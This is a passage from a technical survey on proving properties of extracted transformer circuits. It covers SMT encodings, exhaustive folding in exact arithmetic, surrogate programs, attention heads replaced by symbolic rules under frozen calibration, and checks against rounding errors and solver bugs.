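The difference vector is (1, −1) and its L1 norm is 2. The radius is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 for strings with a single quote and 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 for strings with a double quote. These radii are exact rather than conservative. On `a'b`, raising c<sub>d</sub> by 0.26 and lowering c<sub>s</sub> by 0.26 gives m = 0.02, which flips the answer. In a claim that covers all of D with a single ε, ε can be at most 0.25, the smaller radius.

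The radius also shows that the doubles edge has an effect after all. Deleting it while still letting both entries of r vary reduces the margin on double-quote strings from 1.5 to 0.5 and their radius from 0.75 to 0.25. Edge necessity doesn't reflect these reductions because it depends only on the answers.

With more than two candidates, the radius is the smallest such ratio when the winning token is compared with each rival. The formula requires the last step to be linear, so it does not hold if there is a normalization step between the residual and the logits.

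### Small transformers, and an "unknown"

Somani tried the full procedure on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, built from LeakyReLU, sparsemax and BandNorm. Somani trained it to choose the closing quote and to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket, stopping when it always ranked the right candidate first. Somani then extracted a circuit with 3 edges for quotes and one with 6 edges for brackets, and ran both on all 128 inputs in their domains before calling the solver. The verifier proved all four properties for both circuits: equivalence, invariance, edge necessity and final-residual robustness.

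These models include a final BandNorm, so the robustness proof couldn't use the simple formula. The verifier works in two stages. It first records which branch BandNorm takes on the undisturbed residual and tries to prove that no disturbance up to ε would switch it to another. If that succeeds, BandNorm is affine throughout the region, and the verifier can check in the second stage whether the decision could flip. If the first stage fails, the result is "unknown".

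When Somani retrained the model for a matched comparison, the verifier returned "unknown" on 64 of the 128 inputs in each task. On those inputs, the residual was so close to a boundary between branches that the verifier couldn't rule out a switch, although no disturbance within the tested radii had changed a decision.

A single LeakyReLU can reproduce the problem. Let its input be 0.1, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, and suppose the decision flips only if the output drops below −1. The disturbed input runs from −0.1 to 0.3, so the branch isn't stable, but the output stays between −0.01 and 0.3, well above −1. A verifier that requires a single branch returns "unknown", whereas one that checked both branches would prove the claim. Checking both branches might also prove the claim for Somani's retrained model, or there may be a violation that nobody has found.

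Somani got a proof by removing normalization, which makes the last step linear and lets the radius formula apply directly. But that proof is about a different network, so the claim about the BandNorm model is still open. The instability affected exactly half of each domain, which Somani takes as a sign that it follows some class of inputs and isn't numerical noise. This pattern comes from one training run, and another random seed might not show it.

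A search that times out can still prove robustness over a smaller range of changes than intended. Liao and colleagues divided the region around an input into shells and searched the innermost first. For one input, the search was meant to cover changes up to a size of 0.05 but timed out after ruling out counterexamples up to 0.005. Robustness to larger changes remains undecided.

Removing normalization also made the encoding smaller. Somani counts assertions, the individual constraints passed to the solver. On the same five-edge quote circuit, the count fell from about 113,000 per edge with BandNorm to about 66,000 without it. Each use of BandNorm adds about 50 assertions, so saving 47,000 per edge corresponds to roughly 940 uses per edge, or about 4,700 in total. The count fell again, to about 31,000 per edge, when Somani replaced the learned computation of where each attention head attends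 with a symbolic rule. This figure is for a newly extracted circuit with different edges, so only the per-edge numbers are comparable. With the rules in place, the circuits had no query–key products left, and the verifier again proved all four properties.

### Folding: one prompt at a time

Even 31,000 assertions per edge is a lot for a tiny model. The three-edge quote circuit at GPT-2 scale belongs to an altered copy of the model whose attention heads also follow symbolic rules. Somani avoided the large encoding for this circuit by using a procedure called folding, which handles one prompt at a time.

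1. Insert the prompt. The embeddings become known numbers, and the symbolic rules select the positions that the heads read from.
2. Work out the input to each LeakyReLU as an exact fraction and check its sign. A positive input selects the branch y = x and a negative one selects y = αx. At zero both branches give zero, so either is correct.
3. Substitute the results forward until only the two candidate logits are left, again as exact fractions.
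4. Compare the logits and check the answer against the reference program.

This avoids the exponential growth in branches, because each prompt follows only one combination of them and the exact signs show which one. To test edge necessity, the verifier repeats the calculation with each edge deleted. For invariance, it compares the answers on linked prompts. For robustness, it leaves the disturbance η as an unknown and applies the radius formula.

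The run over all 1,280 prompts took 66.61 seconds. A one-time exact simplification of the circuit took about 16 seconds, and the prompts took the remaining 50 or so, at roughly 40 milliseconds each. The final comparisons took no measurable solver time because each compared two known fractions, which requires no search.

The GPT-2-scale proof is therefore an exhaustive calculation in exact arithmetic. It is a proof for the listed prompts, and because it uses fractions, rounding can't affect the comparisons. But it provides no evidence that SMT solvers can search circuits of this size. Folding bypasses the obstacles that Somani, in the May version of the paper, blamed for the failure of direct encoding at this scale: the products in attention, the branches in sparsemax and BandNorm, and the width and length of the computation.

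Fixing the prompt would in principle also make a query–key product a multiplication of two known numbers, which fits Ataei's finding that listed tokens are the easy case. Softmax would still be a problem for an exact calculation, because the exponential of a fraction is generally not a fraction.

### What the solver adds when listing would do

For claims about a short list of discrete inputs, a solver adds little. Checking equivalence on 1,280 prompts takes 1,280 runs of the circuit. Checking edge necessity for three edges takes another three runs per prompt, for a total of 5,120. Invariance needs no further runs, because the answers are already available to compare. A loop over the prompts also finds every witness to edge necessity, though Somani lists that property among the claims that justify using a solver because it requires finding a witness. The solver formulation does offer a common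 language for all four properties and a second, independent way to get the same answers.

Continuous disturbances are a better reason to use a solver. Even then, checking the final-residual claim for a model without normalization takes only one division per prompt. Search becomes necessary when the disturbance enters earlier in the model and passes through LeakyReLUs or sparsemax, because it can change which branch of these functions applies.

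Hadad and colleagues compare a circuit with the full model by placing a copy of the circuit beside the model and feeding the same input to both. The two together form a single network that a standard verifier can handle. To vary the activations outside the circuit, they give the copy and the model different inputs, and the components missing from the copy take their values from the model. Verifiers for such problems often save time by replacing non-linear functions with upper and lower bounds. Any proof found this way is still valid, but the verifier may fail to prove a true claim.

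A solver is also useful when constraints define a domain with too many inputs to list. If we extend the toy to strings of 50 characters, still with exactly one quote mark, there are 50 × 2 × 2<sup>49</sup> strings, about 56 million billion, which is too many to run one by one. But the proof of equivalence doesn't depend on the length of the string. It needs only c<sub>d</sub> + c<sub>s</sub> = 1, so the same two contradictions cover the larger domain.

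Real circuits rarely simplify this neatly, and theory gives no general guarantee that they will. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given transformer produce a particular output. For a class of transformers common in theoretical work, no algorithm can always decide this if inputs can have any length. Limiting the length makes the problem decidable, since a computer could try every input, but it is still NP-complete, or harder if the limit is written in binary. A solver can be much faster than trying every input, but on some circuits it is no faster.

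Ataei's result for listed tokens shows how structure can help. If one attention head reads eleven tokens, each with ten candidates, there are 10<sup>11</sup> possible inputs. But once the query is fixed, the other tokens' contributions can be treated separately, so finding the exact worst case requires only about a thousand attention scores. The method covers a single head's output in one direction, and a circuit with several layers would need more than this method.

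Some researchers use a solver to look for failures without attempting a proof. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, alternate between running a small transformer on an actual input and using a solver to find a new input that would take a different branch. They first try the branches that seem to influence the output most, and needed further heuristics to limit the growth of constraints in deeper models.

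## When the circuit is too hard to encode: surrogates and installed programs

If a circuit is too large or too nonlinear for a solver, a researcher can fit a small network to the circuit's outputs and verify that network instead. The researcher can also replace the difficult computation in the model with a written rule and prove the claim about the altered model. Somani tried both. Each proof applies only to the small network or the altered model, and finding out what it implies about the original circuit takes further work.

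### Checking a surrogate

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that played games and controlled simple machines, then verified the trees instead of the networks. They proved that one tree never loses a toy game based on Pong, and that another stably balances a pole on a moving cart. They didn't need to prove anything about the networks, because the trees performed just as well and could replace them.

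A surrogate for a circuit has to do more, because the researcher wants to learn about the circuit, not replace it. The procedure in *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* typically works with sequences of five to ten tokens from a small alphabet, and it has four steps.

1. Run the circuit C on every sequence in D and record its answers.
2. Train a small ReLU network S, the surrogate, until it gives the same answer on every sequence.
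3. Search for a short program P that might describe the same behaviour.
4. Use a solver to look for a sequence in D on which P and S disagree.

The candidate programs come from templates. A typical template starts with some state, reads the tokens in order, updates the state whenever a token passes a test, and computes the answer from the final state. Counters, on–off switches and other small state machines fit this pattern.

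The argument that P describes the circuit has two links:

∀x ∈ D: d(S, x) = d(C, x)

∀x ∈ D: P(x) = d(S, x)

If both links hold for every input in the same set D, then P(x) = d(C, x) for every x in D.

The toy circuit from earlier shows what goes wrong otherwise. It compares the number of double quotes with the number of single quotes, and its domain has 24 strings with one quote mark each. Suppose the surrogate instead looks at the first quote mark, which gives the same answer on all 24 strings. Suppose P also matches the first quote mark, and the solver proves that P and the surrogate agree on every three-character string that contains a quote mark. That proof is correct, but on `'"a` the circuit answers "double" while P and the surrogate both answer "single". The conclusion about the circuit holds only for the 24 strings that both links cover.

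Testing the first link on a sample leaves a similar gap, because the surrogate may have an error that the sample missed. If P shares that error, the solver will pass a program that misdescribes the circuit. If P is right where the surrogate is wrong, the solver will report a false counterexample. Running the reported input through the original circuit exposes a false counterexample, but this check can't catch a wrongly passed program because the solver reports no input to run.

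The surrogate seems unnecessary once the first link is exhaustive, because step 1 has already produced a table of the circuit's answers on all of D, and a researcher could compare P with that table directly. A surrogate would be more useful on a domain too large to list, but the researcher would then need another way to prove that it matches the circuit, since fitting it to examples doesn't prove this.

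The surrogate also can't replace the circuit for every kind of claim. Invariance results carry over to the circuit because they depend only on the answers. Results about edge necessity don't carry over, because the surrogate has different edges, and results about robustness don't either, because two networks can give identical answers on D with very different margins.

### One program certified, one refuted

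Somani applied the procedure to two tasks based on the circuits that Gao and colleagues released. For bracket counting, the search found a compact program that matched both the circuit and the surrogate on every input in the bounded domain, and the solver proved the equivalence.

The restriction to short sequences matters because a program that keeps an exact count of brackets could match the circuit perfectly on them and still disagree with it on long ones. Gao and colleagues worked out how their bracket circuit determines whether to close a flat list or a nested one. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. Unlike an exact count, the average shrinks as the list gets longer, so they predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even before pruning.

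On the quote task, by contrast, the solver found an input in the bounded domain on which the candidate program and the circuit disagreed, even though they had agreed on 100% of the examples used for fitting and selection. In that domain's code numbers, the input is [2, 0, 2], which Somani decodes as an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. The program returned "double", while the circuit and the surrogate both returned "single", so the surrogate was not the source of the disagreement.

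This input is a counterexample to the claim that the program describes the circuit, even though most people would say the program gave the better answer, since the only quote mark in the string is a double one. The circuit may have answered oddly because its original task used opening tokens that join a bracket to a quote mark, and a bare quote between exclamation marks looks nothing like them. A test set drawn from that task probably wouldn't include such a string.

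A single counterexample refutes a single program. Somani also reports that no program in the restricted template family matches the circuit throughout D, which refutes the whole family. Some program outside the family must still match, because D is finite and a table that lists the right output for every input is itself a program. It is not known whether a short, readable one exists. Somani suggests using counterexamples to extend the templates, for instance by adding a test on tokens or a state variable.

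### Putting the program inside the model

A surrogate describes a circuit without changing the model. Somani's other method, verified distillation, puts the program into the model, where it helps compute the model's answers.

In a program head, a symbolic rule such as "read from the most recent opening quote" replaces the query–key products and chooses which positions to read from. The rule can refer only to the identities and positions of tokens. The head still copies information with ordinary weight matrices. A value matrix extracts the information from the chosen positions, and an output matrix writes it to the residual stream.

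Before installing any programs at GPT-2 scale, Somani had to deal with normalization, because the starting GPT-2-sized model had sparsemax and LeakyReLU but still used ordinary LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) had shown how to remove LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replace the standard deviation it divides by with a constant, its average over a batch of text, so that only linear operations remain. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model irreparably, so they change one normalization at a time and fine-tune after each change.

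Somani extended the method to the sparsemax model and removed all 25 of its LayerNorms over 5,000 training steps. The validation loss rose by 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056, a small fraction of the increase from training with BandNorm.

Removing normalization may raise the loss by more than 0.0087, because the model that Somani compares against was not trained for the extra 5,000 steps. Baroni and colleagues controlled for this. Their normalization-free version of GPT-2 Small reached a loss of 3.080, lower than the original model's 3.101, but an equally fine-tuned copy that kept its normalization reached 3.013, so removal raised the loss by 0.067.

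With normalization removed, Somani replaced attention heads 7.11 (layer 7, head 11) and 9.0 (layer 9, head 0) with symbolic rules.

### Why retraining can leave a program idle

A rule that replaces a head's attention rarely reproduces it exactly, so the model needs some retraining. The obvious approach is to train the whole model until it performs the task well again.

Training of this kind only favours correct outputs, whatever part of the network produces them. Every weight is free to change, so the model can learn to close quotes through other heads and MLPs. If it does, deleting the installed program may leave the model's correct answers unchanged. A proof about the program would then concern a part that the model doesn't need.

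Somani ran into this even with the model of about 8,000 parameters, and needed three attempts to fix it.

1. Plain retraining restored the right behaviour but bypassed the program. In one run the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, was only 7.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, yet the program was still removable.
2. The next training objective made each replaced head important on its own. The mechanism then moved to another head further downstream.
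3. The last objective suppressed the program heads both singly and together, in the full model and in the circuit. Somani also replaced the new downstream head with a program and extracted the circuit again.

The third attempt produced the small program-based circuits that passed all four checks. At GPT-2 scale (144 heads), retraining the whole model again left the programs removable.

Earlier work on ordinary language models makes this less surprising. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer, another layer often compensates, even in models trained without dropout (a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training). *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar, though usually incomplete, compensation for many individual heads in the later layers. Those models compensated without further training, and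 retraining the whole model gives it many more ways to do so.

### Freezing everything else

For the GPT-2-scale model, Somani made it impossible for training to create bypasses, rather than only discouraging them as in earlier training. This procedure, constrained calibration, trains only the value and output matrices of the program heads and freezes every other parameter. Somani publishes hashes of the frozen parameters so that others can confirm they didn't change. If the heads have GPT-2 Small's usual dimensions, calibration can adjust about 200,000 of the model's roughly 124 million weights.

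The guarantee comes from considering what happens when someone deletes the programs. Let f stand for the frozen parameters, w<sub>0</sub> for the trainable weights before calibration and w for the same weights afterwards. M(f, w) is the model with those parameters. L is the lesion, an operation that sets the contributions of all program heads to zero. Then

L(M(f, w))(x) = L(M(f, w<sub>0</sub>))(x) for every input x.

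Deleting the programs after calibration gives exactly the same model as deleting them before it. The weights trained during calibration affect the rest of the network only through the program heads' outputs, and deleting the programs sets those outputs to zero, which removes any effect of calibration.

Unlike ordinary retraining, calibration can change only the program's contribution. Suppose that on a prompt that needs a double quote, the rest of the model contributes −0.4 to the margin between "double" and "single", and the program contributes 0.1. The total is −0.3, so the model wrongly answers "single". Retraining the whole model might raise the first contribution from −0.4 to 1.2, which corrects the answer but makes the program unnecessary. If calibration instead raises the program's contribution to 2.0, the total is 1.6 and the answer is right. Deleting the program then brings the margin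 back to −0.4, as it would have before calibration. In a real network, the program's output also passes through later layers, so the contributions don't simply add up, but deleting the program still gives the same result before and after calibration.

The identity covers every possible input, whereas the proofs of the four properties cover only D. The identity depends on strictly limiting which parameters can be trained. For example, if calibration could adjust a bias that the lesion didn't remove, training could store part of the solution in that bias.

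The identity applies only when all the program heads are deleted together, so with two programs installed, calibration could in principle train one to substitute for the other. The identity also does not rule out a route around the programs that already existed in the frozen model, which Somani measures separately.

Freezing also limits calibration, because the value matrix can extract only information that the frozen layers have already put at the chosen position. If a behaviour is spread across many components, retraining the readout of one or two heads may not be enough. Somani suggests that fine-tuning might first have to move such a behaviour into a symbolic module, under a similar lesion guarantee.

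### The proof at GPT-2 scale

The resulting model is the calibrated artifact, and the proof is about a three-edge circuit inside it:

embedding → MLP 0 → program head → logits.

MLP 0 is the MLP in the first layer. The plan resembles the quote circuit that Gao and colleagues found, except that an attention head in their circuit had learned to find the opening quote. Here the symbolic rule determines where to look, so the proof covers less learned computation.

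Somani verified the circuit by folding, with these results on the 1,280 prompts in D.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Projected functional equivalence | Holds on all 1,280 prompts |
| Task-relevant invariance | Holds on all 1,280 prompts |
| Edge necessity | 640 witnesses for each of the three edges |
| Final-residual robustness | Holds at ε = 0.01; the smallest certified radius is 0.01515 |

The number of witnesses is exactly half the domain for every edge, probably because the three edges form a single chain. Deleting any one of them cuts the only path from the prompt to the logits, so the circuit should give the same answer to every prompt. That answer would be wrong for half the prompts if D has equal numbers of single and double quotes.

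Edge necessity therefore adds little to equivalence for this circuit, because any chain that answers both kinds of prompt correctly needs all its links. Removing one or more edges breaks the chain, so the circuit is also subset-minimal.

The robustness result is more informative. On the most fragile prompt, every entry of the final residual can move by up to 0.01515 without changing the answer, about 50% more than the tested 0.01. The standard deviations that Somani measured while removing LayerNorm reached about 0.303 near the output of the full model, about 20 times that limit. The 0.01515 limit is for the worst case, where every entry moves in the most damaging direction at once, so random noise would usually have to be much larger to change the answer.

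Installing the programs changed only two of the model's 144 heads but made it slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is 25.57, compared with 24.67 for the normalization-free model. The loss rose by about 0.036, roughly four times the increase measured when normalization was removed.

Somani turned to this constructed model after circuits extracted from the trained model kept narrowly failing tests on unseen prompts. Somani used the same 1,280 prompts to choose the programs, calibrate them, extract the final circuit and verify it, so the perfect agreement is partly a result of fitting. The proof still holds for those prompts, but the agreement is not evidence about others.

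### Judging programs by averages

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) installed many more programs, with a looser test of success. It used a language model to write Python programs that imitate attention heads, one for each of the 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote most of the programs, at a total cost of about $150.

They scored each program by how closely its attention weights overlapped with the real head's. The score, intersection over union, is the sum of the smaller of the two weights at each position, divided by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and a program gives them 1, 0 and 0. The smaller weights add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.54.

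A program can have an imperfect score and still produce the right decision every time, if the weight it misplaces doesn't affect the answer. A program with a high average score can also put weight on the wrong positions for a few prompts. For the small models, Somani accepted a program only if it gave the same projected decision on every input in D, and treated overlap as a diagnostic. The accepted programs only partly matched the heads in which positions got any weight, with overlaps between 0.69 and 0.88.

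Hayes and colleagues then replaced real heads with programs, starting with the best matches, and measured the effect on the whole model. With a quarter of the heads replaced, average perplexity rose by as little as 16%. Accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks didn't fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30–40% of the heads. These results are impressive for short programs, and they come from ordinary pretrained models. But they are averages, so they don't support a claim about every prompt.

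Preserved accuracy doesn't show that the model is using the programs, either. Hayes and colleagues checked this by deleting the same heads instead of replacing them. On the question-answering benchmarks, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results until they affected about half the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of the heads that were easiest to imitate mostly attended to the first token and contributed little. The programs did better than deletion once they replaced heads that the benchmarks depended on. They also gave better perplexity than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

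Replacing heads with programs of the wrong kind did far more damage than deleting the heads. Giving each head a program from a different functional category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% once 5–10% of heads had been replaced. So the replacement test can detect a bad program, even though it often can't distinguish using a good program from deleting the head.

Somani thinks verified distillation might also work on ordinary models with softmax attention, because the verifier never has to encode the frozen rest of the network. Nobody has tested this yet. Any learned component inside the circuit would still need a form suited to exact arithmetic, so MLP 0 in the quote circuit could not keep GPT-2's usual GELU function.

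## Checking the translation, the arithmetic and the solver

Somani's proof at GPT-2 scale covers an exported copy of the circuit that calculates with exact fractions. The model runs as PyTorch code, which rounds almost every result. The proof may not hold for the running model if the export contains a mistake or if rounding changes a decision. A bug in the solver could also make the proof wrong.

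### Replaying what the solver returns

The researcher should run every counterexample from the solver through the original circuit in PyTorch. If the circuit doesn't fail as predicted, the encoding differs from the circuit, and the counterexample helps locate the difference.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the current rules of the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. If two tools disagree about a property, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input, and the organizers run the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. In earlier years they accepted inputs that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool could prove the original property while another refuted a looser one, and both could count as correct. The input now has to meet the limits exactly.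 If the output shows a violation only when the organizers allow a tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup>, the tool still scores, but its result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof.

When the solver finds no counterexample to equivalence, it gives the researcher no input to replay. A proof that an edge is necessary can be replayed, because each witness is an input on which deleting the edge changes the answer. The GPT-2-scale circuit has 640 witnesses for each of its three edges, so a researcher can delete each edge in PyTorch and check that the answer changes in all 1,920 cases.

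### Comparing logits and encodings

When the search finds no counterexample, the researcher can compare the exported circuit's logits with the executed ones on every input in D. Comparing only the answers could miss an encoding error that changes a logit without changing which token has the highest one. Somani reports a largest difference of 1.11 × 10<sup>−8</sup> between the exact candidate logits and PyTorch's.

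Somani also compared the folding procedure with an older, monolithic encoding, which keeps every intermediate variable and branch as a constraint. The two gave identical results on eight anchor prompts. Building the monolithic encoding takes about 494 seconds per prompt, so building it for all 1,280 would have taken about a week. Agreement between the two encodings is evidence that the folding code is correct. Comparing them wouldn't reveal a wrong weight that both took from the export, but the comparison with PyTorch could.

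The monolithic encoding also let Somani check for vacuity by confirming that its 9,216 LeakyReLU constraints can all hold at once. If they had contradicted one another, every search for a failure would have returned "unsatisfiable".

The comparison should cover the circuits with deleted edges as well as the complete one. Suppose the toy quote circuit's rule, "double if m > 0", is mistakenly encoded as "double if m ≥ 0". In the complete circuit, m is never 0 on any of the 24 strings, so every logit and every answer still matches. But deleting either edge by replacing its count with the average makes m = 0 on all 12 single-quote strings. The original rule still correctly answers "single" on these strings, so neither edge is necessary. The faulty encoding answers "double", which makes both edges look necessary.

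Ordinary tests can easily miss this kind of slip. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a collection of solver-checking tools written entirely by AI agents. A review deliberately introduced 18 faults into one parser, the code that reads a formula into the checker. The agents' original tests missed 15 of them, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal".

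### Planting a fault

A researcher can also create a violation on purpose and check that the search finds it. To test an equivalence check, the researcher can change the reference program's answer on a single prompt. The solver should then return that prompt. If it reports "unsatisfiable", the encoding or the search is faulty. To test a robustness check, the researcher can raise ε above the known limit. The toy circuit's smallest radius is 0.25, so a search at ε = 0.26 should find a violation. The GPT-2-scale circuit should fail at ε = 0.016, just above its smallest certified radius.

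Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whole verifiers this way. They trained 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while classifying nearby inputs correctly, so that the usual quick attacks wouldn't find the failures. Any reported proof that a network classifies every input correctly in a region containing one of its chosen inputs must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three established tools: Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition.

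One reason for building the test was an incident in 2023, when Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark. The proofs turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it used. Comparing tools hadn't revealed this because no competing tool could find a counterexample.

### How large a margin is enough

Suppose that rounding moves each candidate's logit by at most δ, and that the exact circuit prefers token y to token s by a margin m. The worst case is that rounding lowers y's logit by δ and raises s's by δ. The executed margin is then

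(exact logit of y − δ) − (exact logit of s + δ) = m − 2δ.

The exact and executed decisions are therefore the same whenever m is greater than 2δ. If the exact logits are 1.00 and 0.97, an error of up to 0.01 in each logit cannot change the decision. An error of up to 0.02 could, because the executed logits could be 0.98 and 0.99.

For Somani's circuit, 2δ is 2.22 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. The smallest certified radius, 0.01515, is the smallest margin divided by the L1 norm of the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. Even if that norm were only 1, the smallest margin would be nearly 700,000 times 2δ, and the norm is probably much larger because the vectors have 768 entries. So rounding the measured size can't change any of the 1,280 answers.

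This argument requires δ to be the largest error on any prompt in D, measured with the format and hardware the circuit will use. Showing that edges are necessary requires the same measurement for the circuits with deleted edges.

To establish robustness, the researcher has to calculate a limit on the rounding error throughout the region, because nobody can measure it by running the circuit on infinitely many disturbances. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for whole networks that classify images and other data. The method adds up the possible error layer by layer, then requires the executed margin at the original input to exceed the sum of three quantities: the most that the exact margin can change within the region, the possible rounding error at the original input, and the possible rounding error anywhere in the region.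 In Somani's circuit, only the final linear step comes after the disturbance, so this limit should be easy to calculate.

### The BF16 episode

While removing LayerNorm from the GPT-2-sized model, Somani replaced the standard deviations with fixed constants and merged those constants into the neighbouring weights. The merge is algebraically exact, but rounding at first changed the model's outputs noticeably.

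The cause was BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even whole numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0, while (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1. The merge had changed the order of operations in the same way.

Somani repeated the merge in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the two models in 32-bit arithmetic. The largest logit difference was then 6.58 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, and the models always agreed on the top token. So the merge was correct, but this comparison doesn't cover a model that someone later runs in BF16.

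### Networks that pass in theory and fail when run

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that rounding could make a guarantee from the verifier MIPVerify false. MIPVerify looks for small changes to an image that would alter its classification. They dimmed each image until it only just passed the robustness check, then tried tiny random changes near the decision boundary. They tested 64 images on each of five PyTorch implementations of the same network and found misclassified images in 82 of the 320 cases. The count ranged from 8 to 32 per implementation because each one rounds differently.

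Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for ε = 0.09999, to leave room for numerical error, guarantees nothing unless someone has shown that the error is smaller than the gap.

Part of the problem was that MIPVerify used floating-point arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because the verifier would still be checking a different network from the one people run. They built networks with hidden switches based on sums such as 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup>, which comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another had a switch that depended on the order of addition. On a GPU in PyTorch, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time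 and 98.11% in batches of ten. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed the precision switch.

These failures needed either carefully chosen inputs or sabotaged weights. Murray looked for failures in three ordinarily trained image models, using a certifier that has a machine-checked proof of correctness and does its own calculations exactly. Murray found no false certificates at the usual perturbation sizes. Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in one model's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. The model's outputs in exact arithmetic barely changed, and its accuracy stayed at 98.33%. But the large numbers caused large rounding errors, and 24 of the 9,549 certified images had a misclassified neighbour within the certified distance.

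So rounding is probably a minor risk for a circuit that researchers trained themselves and whose margins they have measured, but it is a serious one if the weights come from somebody they don't trust. The running environment also matters, because a deployed model may not add numbers in the same order every time. *TAO* (2025) lists scheduling and the merging of GPU operations among the causes. A δ from one run should therefore come with a generous allowance.

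Verifying the floating-point code directly would avoid the gap, but current tools often fail at it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compared eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. CBMC, which gave the most correct verdicts, got 375 tasks right and 69 wrong in its best configuration, and reached no verdict on the rest.

### Solver bugs

SMT solvers are large programs, and some of their bugs produce wrong answers. In *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) counted just under 150 reported soundness bugs in Z3 over more than three years, and just under 50 in CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, over more than eight. These bugs were reported before researchers began testing solvers with large numbers of automatically generated formulas. In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using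 Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020) used such formulas to find 29 previously unknown critical bugs across seven solvers.

Bugs still turn up in solvers. Philipp found that Z3, in its default configuration, reports "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula about finite sets. With certain non-default options, it makes the same mistake on some problems with integer division. A circuit encoded in linear real arithmetic needs neither finite sets nor integer division.

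Wrong answers are also rare on ordinary problems. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) ran tuned versions of cvc5 on 78,844 competition problems and observed no wrong answers. For most circuit claims, a false proof is therefore more likely to come from a mistake in the researcher's encoding than from a solver bug.

### Certificates

A certificate is a record of a proof that a much simpler program can check. For linear constraints, it can be a list of multipliers. The earlier example had the constraints x + y > 3, 1 > x and 1 > y. Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives x + y + 2 > x + y + 3, or 2 > 3, which is impossible. The certificate is the list (1, 1, 1), and checking it takes only multiplication and addition. Such lists rest on a result called Farkas' lemma and can be short. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) notes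 that a contradiction in d variables needs at most d + 1 of the constraints.

For a network with ReLUs, the proof is a tree of cases with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) sets out this method for neural-network verifiers, which can wrongly report "unsatisfiable" because they usually calculate in floating point. If that happens, the check fails at one of the branches and the user gets a warning. The drawback is that the tree may have an enormous number of branches. A general method for producing short proofs may not exist, and finding one would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

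The checker also has to be correct. Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used proof checker, read −010 as −8, which led it to accept a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. A solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier constraints, so it produced a valid proof of a different problem from the one in its input. A checker should therefore read the original formula itself and not rely on the solver's version of it.

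### When a second solver or a certificate is worth the cost

Running a second solver takes little time or effort if the first query took seconds, since most solvers accept the same SMT-LIB file. If the two disagree, at least one has a bug, but they may also agree because they share an error. Two solvers that Philipp tested, Boolector and Bitwuzla, interpreted the same construct incorrectly and both returned "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula. A second solver also can't detect a bad translation, because it receives the same faulty formula.

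A certificate is more valuable after a long search with many branches, especially if the verifier used floating-point arithmetic or if other people will rely on the result without being able to repeat the search. Certification need not be slow. Philipp certified 3,726 queries from a program verifier and checked the last step of their translation in about 1,345 seconds, compared with about 1,405 seconds for the original verification. But the checkers cover only the kinds of formula that this verifier produces, and building them took tens of thousands of lines of code.

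Neither would add much to the GPT-2-scale proof, where the solver only compares known fractions. A second, independently written program for the exact arithmetic would be a better test. The original calculation took just over a minute, so the new program could probably cover all 1,280 prompts instead of eight.

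## From the circuit to the model it came from

Somani's proof at GPT-2 scale compares a three-edge circuit with a written rule. To conclude that the model closes quotes in this way, one would also have to show that the full model gives the same answers as the circuit and that it needs the circuit to give them.

### Three claims and three searches

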